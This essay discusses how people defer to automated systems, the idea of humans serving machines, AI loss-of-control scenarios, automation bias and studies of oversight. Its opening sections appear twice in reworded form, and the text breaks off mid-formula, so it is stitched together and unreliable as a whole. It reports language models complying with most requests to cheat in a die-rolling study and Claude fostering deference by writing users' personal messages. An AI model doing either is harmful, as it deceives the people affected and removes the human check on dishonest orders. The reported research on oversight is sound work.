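# Delegating decisions to machines, losing control of advanced AI, and the case for oversight

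## What "humans serving machines" means, and the terms the question needs

The idea that people serve machines that should be serving them is more than 160 years old. Writers first applied it to steam engines and factories. Today they apply it mostly to software that assigns work, orders what people see online and decides claims, and to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that may come to do most thinking work better than people do. Some critics say that people have already handed too many decisions to software. Others fear that a future AI system, more capable than its makers, could become impossible to stop. Both groups ask for human control, but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

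The argument resurfaced in November 2026. The National reported that Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi on 2 November that AI must serve people, "not the other way around". He said there should be no "handoff to AI" and that he wanted no debate on the point. Two days later he wrote on X that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", according to The Tribune, and that this requirement should ultimately constrain how fast AI advances. He also objected to a future in which people do only what "AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He had been saying similar things since at least 14 September, when, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), he named two ways AI could go very badly: people lose control of the future to AI, or power becomes concentrated in a single person or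 company. By 30 November OpenAI had turned these concerns into a proposal for limits on superintelligence, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) covered.

Critics replied that the future Altman opposes has already arrived. O'Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, called his position incoherent. In many industries, O'Shei wrote, the rewards already go to whoever uses AI the most and the best, and a programmer who refuses AI coding tools will fall behind colleagues and lose the job. *인간이 AI의 도구가 되는 시대, 모던타임즈의 비극 재현될까*, a Korean opinion piece in OhmyNews, makes a similar argument and compares the present with Chaplin's factory film *Modern Times*. It says that couriers accept awkward deliveries so that the dispatch algorithm keeps assigning them work, and that YouTubers plan their videos around what the platform's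 algorithm will promote.

### From steam engines to learning machines

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, put the idea into print in 1863. His letter "Darwin among the Machines", published in a Christchurch newspaper, applied Darwin's theory to machines. He argued that machines were improving far faster than any animal, and that people were making their own successors by refining them and giving them more power to regulate themselves. He expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and to live fairly comfortably, probably better than they had in the wild.

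Altman uses the same animal in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, where he rejects a gradual handover of control to AI, whether accidental or intentional, and says, "I don't want to be a Labrador." A Labrador may live very well, but it has no say in how it lives, so a promise of kind treatment does not answer the complaint.

Butler's letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find they cannot do this, their servitude has already begun. In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a country that has destroyed most of its machinery, and three chapters set out the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do so. Its imaginary author argues that machines without wishes could come to rule people through competition. Machines cannot struggle for existence, so people do it for them, and anyone who declines a better machine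 falls behind his rivals. (O'Shei's argument about programmers has the same structure.) A second Erewhonian scholar disagrees, arguing that machines are extra limbs kept outside the body, and that people no more serve them than they serve their own arms.

Karl Marx had meanwhile described the servitude as a fact of factory life. In handicraft the worker uses a tool, he wrote in the first volume of *Capital* (1867), but in the factory "the machine makes use of him". He meant this literally, because a craftsman starts the tool and sets its pace, whereas a mill hand has to follow the movements of an engine. Marx thought the aims being served were the owner's, since the engine had none. The owner bought it, set its speed and kept what it produced, and Marx thought that workers who smashed machines had mistaken the instrument for the people using it against them. Much of the modern argument over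 software at work concerns the same distinction between a machine and the people who use it.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), held both worries at different times. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he was closer to Marx. He argued that an organisation that uses people as cogs and levers has made them parts of a machine, even though they are flesh and blood. He also discussed a French reviewer's idea of a machine that governs. He thought such a machine would be helpless by itself, and the danger was that a group of people would use it to increase their control over everyone else.

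Ten years later, in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (1960), his concern had shifted. By then a program had learned to play draughts well enough to beat its programmer. Wiener argued that a learning machine may find strategies nobody planned, rejecting the view that a machine can do only what its maker foresees. It may also act so fast that people understand what it is doing only after the damage is done. If people cannot step in partway, he argued, they should be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. He added that even careful people face another difficulty, because they want a servant who is both intelligent and obedient, and complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together.

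The Catholic Church has since taken up the subject in *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical, or formal letter from a pope to the Church, dated May 2026. In a chapter headed "Technology and dominance", Leo begins with digital power and the "technocratic paradigm", his predecessor Francis's name for the habit of treating the world as material to master. He then turns to AI, which he calls "a valuable tool that requires vigilance", and to responsibility and transparency in governing it. That order puts him closer to Marx and the Wiener of 1950 than to Butler. An earlier part of the encyclical restates subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that a higher body should not take over decisions that a lower one can make. Catholic thinkers developed the principle for states and communities, but it is easy to apply to the question of which decisions people should keep.

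### Three claims inside one slogan

"Humans serve machines" can mean that people do work that machines assign. We can check this claim by asking where a worker's instructions come from and what happens if the worker declines them. The machine need not be clever. Marx's example was a steam engine, and a very simple program can assign delivery jobs.

"Humans serving machines" can also mean that machines shape people's choices without ordering anyone to do anything. A video site, for example, puts some items at the top of the screen and others where few people will scroll. This influence is harder to establish than assigned work, because one has to know what the viewer would have chosen otherwise. Influence alone is also a weak charge, since shop windows influence people too. To call it service, a critic has to show that it benefits somebody or something other than the person whose choices it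 changes.

The phrase can also mean that machines pursue ends of their own at people's expense. This claim need not imply that machines have minds. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that people readily say a corporation "wants" to raise its share price. It treats an AI system the same way once the system's behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, and takes no view on whether the system is conscious. The claim does require that the system steers towards a result that neither its owner nor its users chose, and continues when the result leaves them worse off.

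One of these claims can be true without the other. A dispatch program can assign every job in a city and still do exactly what the delivery company wants. The couriers then receive their orders through a machine, but the orders come from the company. An AI system with ends of its own might pursue them without assigning work to anyone. One situation can also lead to the other. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay whose author speaks only for himself, companies that run faster without human managers push all the others to give up theirs, until the market serves the demands of machines at least as much as those of people. This kind of slow loss of influence, in which no machine seizes power, is called gradual disempowerment.

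On this view, Altman and his critics were partly arguing about different things. Altman objected to AI systems deciding what people get rewarded for. In O'Shei's example, a programmer's employer has decided to reward output, which AI tools raise. That may be a bad deal for the programmer, and O'Shei is right that a freedom to opt out is worth little when using it means losing a career, but no AI system set the terms. O'Shei concludes that the only question left is whether today's systems count as superintelligent. I think he is wrong about his own examples, because what matters in them is who decides, and a manager could have made the same decision without AI.

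## What "humans serving machines" means, and the terms the question needs

The idea that people serve machines that should be serving them is more than 160 years old. Writers first applied it to steam engines and factories. Today they apply it mostly to software that assigns work, orders what people see online and decides claims, and to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that may come to do most thinking work better than people do. Some critics say that people have already handed too many decisions to software. Others fear that a future AI system could become more capable than its makers and that no one could stop it. Both groups ask for human control, but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

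On 2 November 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that AI must serve people, "not the other way around". He said there should be no "handoff to AI" and wanted no debate on the point, The National reported. Two days later he wrote on X that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should in the end constrain AI progress, according to The Tribune. He also objected to a future in which people do only what "AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He had been making the point since at least 14 September, when, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), he named two ways for AI to go very badly: people lose control of the future to AI, or power collects in a single person or company. By 30 November OpenAI had turned the idea into a proposal for limits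 on superintelligence, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) covered.

Critics replied that the future Altman opposes has already arrived. O'Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, called his position incoherent. O'Shei wrote that many industries already reward whoever uses AI the most and the best, and that a programmer who refuses AI coding tools will fall behind colleagues and lose the job. *인간이 AI의 도구가 되는 시대, 모던타임즈의 비극 재현될까*, a Korean opinion piece in OhmyNews, gives a similar answer and likens the present to Chaplin's factory film *Modern Times*. The columnist wrote that couriers accept awkward deliveries so that the dispatch algorithm will choose them, and that YouTubers plan videos around what the platform's algorithm will pick up.

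### From steam engines to learning machines

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, put the idea of humans serving machines into print in 1863. His letter "Darwin among the Machines", published in a Christchurch newspaper, applied Darwin's theory to engines. He argued that machines were improving far faster than any animal, and that people were making their own successors by refining machines and giving them more power to regulate themselves. He expected humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and to probably live better than they had in the wild.

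Altman uses the same animal in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, where he rejects a gradual handover of control to AI, accidental or intentional, and adds, "I don't want to be a Labrador." A Labrador may live very well, but it has no say in how it lives, so a promise of kind treatment does not address his objection.

Butler's letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find they cannot do this, their servitude has already begun. In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a country that has destroyed much of its machinery, and three chapters set out the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do so. Its imaginary author argues that machines could come to rule people even though machines cannot fight for their own survival. People do the struggling for them, because anyone who declines a better machine falls behind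 his competitors. (O'Shei's argument about programmers is similar.) A second Erewhonian scholar disagrees, saying that machines are extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies. On that view, it makes little sense to speak of serving them.

Karl Marx had meanwhile described the servitude as a fact of factory life. In handicraft the worker uses a tool, he wrote in the first volume of *Capital* (1867), but in the factory "the machine makes use of him". He meant this literally, since a craftsman moves his tool but a mill hand has to follow the machine's movements. The machine's owner decided how to use it and kept the profit, and Marx did not think the machine itself wanted anything. He thought workers who smashed machines had yet to learn to distinguish the machinery from capital's use of it. Much of the modern argument over software at work concerns the same distinction.

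Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), emphasised different worries at different times. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he was closer to Marx. He argued that an organisation that uses people as cogs and levers has made them parts of a machine, even if the parts are flesh and blood. He also discussed a French reviewer's idea of a machine that governs. Wiener thought that such a machine would be helpless by itself, and that the danger was that some group of people would use it to increase their control over everyone else.

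By 1960, a program had learned to play draughts well enough to beat the man who wrote it. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published that year, Wiener argued that a learning machine may find strategies its maker did not foresee, and may act so fast that people understand what it is doing only after the damage is done. If people cannot step in partway, he argued, they should be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. He also raised a difficulty that more careful instructions would not remove, which is that people want a servant who is both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together.

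The Catholic Church has since taken up the subject in *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical (a formal letter from a pope to the Church) dated May 2026. Its chapter "Technology and dominance" begins with digital power and the "technocratic paradigm", a phrase Leo's predecessor Francis used for the habit of treating the world as material to master. The chapter then turns to AI itself, under the heading "A valuable tool that requires vigilance", and to responsibility and transparency in governing it. That order suggests a concern closer to Marx's, and to Wiener's in 1950, than to Butler's. An earlier part of the encyclical discusses subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that a higher body should not take over decisions that a lower one can make for itself. Catholic thinkers developed the principle for states and communities, but it is easily applied to the question of which decisions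 people should keep.

### Three claims inside one slogan

"Humans serve machines" can mean that people do work that machines assign. One can check this claim by asking where a worker's instructions come from and what happens if the worker refuses them. The machine need not be intelligent. The machine Marx described was a steam engine, and a very simple program can assign delivery jobs.

"Humans serving machines" can also mean that machines shape people's choices without giving orders. For example, a video site puts some items at the top of the screen and others where few people will scroll. This is harder to establish than assigned work, because one has to know what the viewer would have chosen otherwise. Shop windows influence people too, so to call this service, a critic has to show that the influence benefits someone or something other than the person whose choices it changes.

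"Humans serving machines" can also mean that machines pursue ends of their own at people's expense. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that we can speak of a corporation "wanting" to maximise shareholder value, and treats an AI system the same way once its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, without needing to settle whether it is conscious. The system must, however, steer towards a result that neither its owner nor its users chose, and carry on when that result leaves them worse off.

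Either claim can be true without the other. A dispatch program can assign every job in a city while doing exactly what the delivery company wants, so the couriers are taking the company's orders through a machine. An AI system with goals of its own might pursue them without assigning work to anyone. One can also lead to the other. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives its author's views rather than the company's, describes a scenario in which businesses that run faster without human managers push everyone else to give up control too, until the market may serve the demands of machines at least as much as those of people. This kind of slow loss of influence, in which no machine seizes power, is called gradual disempowerment.

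Altman and his critics were therefore partly discussing different things. Altman objected to AI systems deciding what people get rewarded for. O'Shei's programmer answers to an employer who has decided to reward output, on the assumption that AI tools raise it. That may be a bad deal for the programmer, and O'Shei has a point that the freedom to opt out is worth little if opting out ends a career. But the employer set the terms, not an AI system. O'Shei concludes that the only question left is whether today's systems count as superintelligent. His own example counts against this conclusion, because what matters in it is who decides, and a manager with a spreadsheet could have made the same decision.

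### Control as four powers

A person controls a system to the extent that they can set its goal, see what it does, correct it and take the task back. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reviews how several fields use the word "control" and quotes a similar definition from management research, "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Control in that tradition also involves observation, because people must be able to see an action to constrain it.

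A navigation app shows all four powers at work. The driver sets most of the goal by typing in an address. The app fills in the rest, typically by looking for the fastest route, though the driver may never have thought about whether she wanted the fastest. She can see the route and the expected arrival time on the map, but she may not be able to see why the app chose that route, or whether it is sending a few hundred other drivers down the same side street. She can easily correct the app by taking a different turning, and it will work out a new route. She can also take the task back by switching off the phone and driving on. This last power looks like the safest of the four, but it depends on her own ability to find the way, so it is of little use to a stranger in the city at night.

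A courier using the same app has less control over it. The company's software enters the address and may record every departure from the route. The courier can see the map as well as any other driver, but he cannot change the destination, and switching off the phone may end his shift. The company holds these powers instead, and it could change the routing rules whenever it wished. Describing a system as "under human control" is therefore not very informative unless the description specifies which humans.

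A more extreme version of the app would drive the car to its own destination regardless of what anyone typed, hide the route, and keep running when people tried to switch it off. Neither the driver, the company, nor the app's maker would then hold the powers. This is absurd for a navigation app, but it is roughly what people who worry about superintelligence have in mind.

Chin and colleagues start from the wider idea of control. They complain that researchers discuss loss of control at length without saying what control is, and they define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Travelling faster than light fails this definition because it isn't plausibly attainable, and winning a fair lottery fails because nobody can do it reliably. The goal must also not be a foregone conclusion, so humanity does not control the sunrise, which will happen anyway.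 They call whoever sets the goal an "entity" and whatever the entity uses to reach it a "system".

Chin and colleagues argue that an entity needs four things to be in control. Office heating illustrates most of them. The people in charge must be able to choose a temperature and later change their minds. The system must run a loop in which it senses the temperature, decides what to do and acts. It must also have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which a small heater lacks in a hard winter. Chin and colleagues call this capacity "requisite variety", a term they take from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goal of the whole, which matters much more for a company, whose parts are people, than for a thermostat.

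The same definition of control applies to a person, a group and humanity, but the requirements for meeting it differ. A person is in control when she can decide what she wants from her life and reliably bring it about. A group, such as a company or a government, first has to settle on shared goals, and its members also have goals of their own. For example, a delivery company gets its parcels out on time only if its drivers also aim to arrive on time. Humanity is the most loosely organized of the three, with no governing body, and its goals include a reliable supply of food. Control at one scale does not guarantee control at another. A company may get everything it wants from a piece of software while the people who work under that software lose control over their own day.

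This wide sense and the four powers can lead to different answers. A driver with full command of her navigation app may still sit in a traffic jam and miss her appointment. Conversely, Chin and colleagues suggest that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without direct control over AI systems. That may be unreliable, since people who cannot correct a system depend on it continuing to behave well. Chin and colleagues also require that an entity can reset its goals. The well-fed Labrador does not meet this requirement, because it cannot decide on another life.

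The wide definition covers so much that even a farmer who loses his harvest to hail has lost some control, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have long been possible. But it also includes harms that the four powers leave out. For example, a court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence can no longer serve its purpose, although no machine has gained control of anything. The four powers are the more precise test of whether anyone can stop a particular AI system.

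### The remaining terms

Delegation means handing a decision or task to a system while keeping at least the formal right to change the arrangement or take it back. As the example of the stranger in the city shows, a person can keep that right after losing the ability to use it.

Oversight means that people check a system or its maker and have the authority and means to change what happens. Public oversight is oversight required by law. Manheim and Homewood distinguish oversight from control mainly by timing and level. Control works before or during a system's operation and tries to prevent failures, while oversight either reviews what happened or sets policy from above. Appeals against automated decisions and duties to report accidents are both forms of oversight. Oversight that aims to prevent harm also needs control, because detecting a problem does little good if nobody can stop the system.

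A human in the loop is a person who must approve, or can override, an automated decision. Manheim and Homewood warn that this person sometimes only ticks a box, which gives an automated process a "veneer of human oversight". They also show that the label depends on where one draws the system's boundary. An inspector at the end of an automated production line may count as an outside check on the line, or as the human in the loop of a larger system. The inspector does the same job either way, so one can't tell much from the label about whether the inspector can change anything.

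Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. The term is a newer name for the condition Wiener set out in 1960. Alignment does not depend on how the system affects anyone else, so a dispatch program that exploits couriers because its owner wants it to is still aligned.

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Journalists often use the word more loosely, to mean machines more intelligent than the smartest humans, as Das (2025) does in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*. The two definitions differ enough to cause confusion. Altman said in Abu Dhabi that AI was now "mostly smarter" than the smartest scientists, which nearly meets the loose definition. In the same conversation he said that AI could do "a lot of parts" of many white-collar jobs,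 which falls well short of the strict definition.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system and have no realistic way to regain that ability. Other definitions are broader. One of those collected by Chin and colleagues covers any case in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI adequately and unintended consequences follow, even if people regain control an hour later. Another group of researchers would rate each case by its severity and duration. Under the strict definition, a program that runs unchecked until an engineer cuts the power is a failure of control, possibly a very harmful one, but not a loss of control. People do seem to have control they could lose, since the driver who ignores her navigation app and turns left has the power the definition describes, though some writers argue that humans never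 controlled such systems.

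## How people come to defer to automated advice

A driver can ignore her navigation app, but she rarely does. The app has been right on most of her journeys, and she would have to stop and study a map to check it. After a few years of using it, she may not know the town well enough to judge its directions. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available information shows that it is wrong. Much of the early research on it used simulated cockpits.

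People can defer to automated advice without being careless or stupid. Suppose a clerk checks invoices that software has already approved, and one approval in 50 is a mistake. A proper check takes her five minutes and catches half of the mistakes. On average she needs 100 checks, or more than eight hours, to find one mistake. With other work waiting, she starts to skim. Skimming finds fewer mistakes, so the software appears more reliable, which gives her another reason to skim. She also has to write a note explaining any payment she stops, while approving one takes a single click. After a year she is out of practice at recognising a bad invoice, although she is still the human in the loop and her name is on every approval.

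### Bainbridge's leftover operator

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described most of these steps in industrial plants and on flight decks. In her account, designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the automatic system in case it fails.

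Citing experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Some plants made operators keep a written log to force them to pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Operators also lose skill when they stop running a process by hand. An experienced operator changes a process smoothly with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. Someone who has spent months watching an automated process may have become a beginner again, and he takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when he needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never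 have learned those skills.

The most difficult problem Bainbridge raised is that monitoring a computer's decisions is "an impossible task" even for an alert, well-practised operator. A company installs the computer because it can decide faster than the operator and take more factors into account. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if his judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why anyone should prefer it when he and the computer disagree.

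As remedies, she suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. If they have to monitor the details of the computer's decisions, the computer must decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even when this is less efficient. She also thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might need the greatest investment in training, which is a difficulty for companies that automate to spend less on operators.

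### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies and from what she knew of industrial plants. In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied the problem in experiments for NASA. *Automation*, Skitka's report to the agency, describes one with 80 undergraduates. Each student completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes, using a joystick to track a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of the students had an automated aid that displayed a message when they needed to respond to something. Skitka told them that the instruments, unlike the aid, were always accurate.

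In six of the 100 events that needed a response, the aid displayed nothing. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, compared with 0.18 for students with only the instruments. Skitka called these misses omission errors. In another six events, the aid displayed an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, and only one student made none of these commission errors.

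The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were. But they still followed most of the wrong ones. This suggests that surveys of whether people trust a system are a poor guide to whether they check it.

The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it, because its help on ordinary events outweighed the new errors. But this count treats a missed engine warning and a missed radio call as equal, so whether the benefit justifies the new errors depends on which events are involved.

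Skitka then tested several remedies on another 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either type of error, though the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve and could not watch full time. Adding the word "Verify" to each message did not help, and neither did telling students that they must verify the messages. Only explaining automation bias to them beforehand helped. Students who got this training made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 for students with the usual training, but they missed just as many events when the aid displayed nothing. These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to make an automated process safe by adding another person or an on-screen reminder.

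Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a similar test in airline-style cockpits with professional pilots, who have more at stake than undergraduates earning course credit. Trying to make some of the pilots feel more accountable did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only by looking back through the results. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable, check the automation and avoid errors. The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues they had expected but that had not been there, so a reviewer who is asked whether she checked may sincerely give a wrong answer.

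### Lost attention or lost skill?

People who check less because they are paying less attention might recover within a day of the machine being switched off. A lost skill takes longer to rebuild, and someone has to notice that it is gone. The best-known recent evidence on deskilling, the loss of an ability through disuse, comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during the examination. Because the centres used it on some days and not others, the researchers could compare examinations without AI before and after the doctors had become used to having it. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at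 least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A drop of six percentage points matters to patients, because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers. In the same three months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted examinations, slightly less often than before they began using AI, though this difference could be chance. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, however, had estimated that such software raised detection by about eight points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of this gain may reflect lower detection in the comparison group, if doctors in the trials had already become worse at working without AI.

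Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, who warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop. The doctors were also much busier in the later period. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. A busier doctor may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

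Even if AI did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced are unlikely to change much in skill over a few months, which also counts against their own title. They suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Lower motivation and focus would fit a three-month drop better than the loss of an ability built up over decades, and would be easier to reverse. A follow-up over several years, or with trainees who had never worked without AI, would better test Bainbridge's worry.

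Deskilling matters when people need the lost skill to notice a mistake or to take the task back. It isn't always a loss of control. For example, few people can still navigate by the stars, but most don't need to.

### Responsibility and the convenience of not knowing

The explanatory note takes the clerk little effort, but she has to write it only when she overrides the software. She is also responsible for the mistake if she overrides it wrongly, whereas she can point to the software if she approves what it approved. The evidence that this affects people's behaviour is less direct than the evidence on attention. In Skitka's first experiment, students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both types, though a correlation among 39 students does not show which came first.

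In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied responsibility among people who give a machine its instructions. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers, up to six cents a roll. About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine. About 75% were honest when they had to specify the number it should report for each roll, about half when they chose example data to train it, and about 15% when they turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

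This is probably because someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to spell out the lie. The participants set the goal themselves, so they were not deferring to advice, but they gave up knowing what the machine would do, and many seem to have found that convenient. The sums were tiny, so the experiment does not show what people would do with a company's accounts.

In a later experiment, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more cheating from language models (the technology behind chatbots) than from other people. In a version about declaring income for tax, the difference was small. Compliance differed far more: across the two tasks, people complied with roughly 25% to 40% of requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while language models complied with roughly 60% to 95%. The developers of those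 models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) have since replaced them, so the percentages are out of date. But a person may refuse an employer's dishonest order, and the employer loses that check when the order goes to a machine that complies.

### Advice in fluent prose

A warning on a gauge gives an operator little to evaluate. A language model can give reasons and sources with its answer, and these sometimes make mistakes harder to catch, even though they should help people notice them.

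In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model connected to a library of medical texts, along with the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

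The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The danger was in the 48 decisions where the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the doctors judged the sources themselves, so a doctor who was already wavering may have been readier to see support. The result still makes sense if doctors were taking a shortcut. Comparing a source with an answer is much quicker than working out whether the answer is right for the patient, though a source can support a wrong answer.

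Chanda and colleagues had also used a common safeguard, making people commit to an answer before they saw the machine's. This reduces over-reliance, according to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that check software for security flaws. The summary also reports that explanations can make over-reliance worse, but that they help when checking the machine's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. This matches the clerk's situation, where whether the clerk checks depends on how much effort it takes.

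*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports less encouraging results for medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched to the AI's side of a medical threshold 67 times, correcting 29 mistakes but abandoning 38 correct judgements. Time pressure did not make them give way to the AI more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

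Published rates of automation bias are hard to compare unless one knows which decisions were counted. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports a rate of about 7%, or 38 of 560 assessments. Calculated the same way, the rate for doctors who used CORA would be about 2%, or 17 of 736. But in most of those decisions the doctors could not have made the mistake, because they were already wrong or CORA was right. In the 48 decisions where a correct doctor faced a wrong answer from CORA, the doctors gave up their own answer about 35% of the time.

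Many people now ask language models what to say to a partner or whether a friend has treated them badly. Researchers cannot simply count errors in this advice because, unlike medical questions, these questions may have no right answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for deference to this kind of advice in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They used an automated tool to rate whether a conversation could lead a user to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or act against the user's own values.

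Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to someone they were attracted to, and Claude wrote the full messages and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and one wrote, "it wasn't me".

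Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did afterwards. In conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could reflect changes in Claude, in how people use it, or in who submits ratings. Users also rated the flagged conversations higher than average. A company that trains its models on such ratings may unintentionally encourage deference.

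### When deferring is the better choice

People also ignore machines they ought to follow. Bainbridge mentioned an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. She also described a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made all the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

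Psychologists call people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes algorithm aversion, a term from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They asked people to bet on either their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including some bad ones, were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it do better than a person. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

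The same person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. The doctors who used CORA kept their own wrong answer in about 36% of the cases where CORA had the right one. Conditions also differ between experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the model's mistakes before asking them to choose, while the students in Skitka's simulator were busy and got no on-screen warning that the aid had failed. Most offices are probably more like the simulator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

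Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, but improve on the person alone when the person was better. Combinations did worse on decisions than on creative tasks such as writing.

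Most of those experiments used older systems, but trials with language models have produced similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from AI, summarises several of them. Goh and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In their 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In Everett and colleagues' 2026 trial, doctors diagnosed better with AI, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but again they did not clearly beat the AI alone. However, when Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians advice from a deliberately biased AI, the clinicians became less accurate, even when the advice came with visual explanations. Deferring works well when the system is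 good, but clinicians cannot always tell whether it is.

### How many errors survive a review

A little arithmetic shows how much protection a reviewer offers. Suppose that a share e of a system's decisions is wrong, that someone really reviews a share r of them, and that a reviewer who looks at a wrong decision spots the mistake with probability d. Reviewers then remove a share rd of the errors, and the remaining error rate is

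e(1 − rd)

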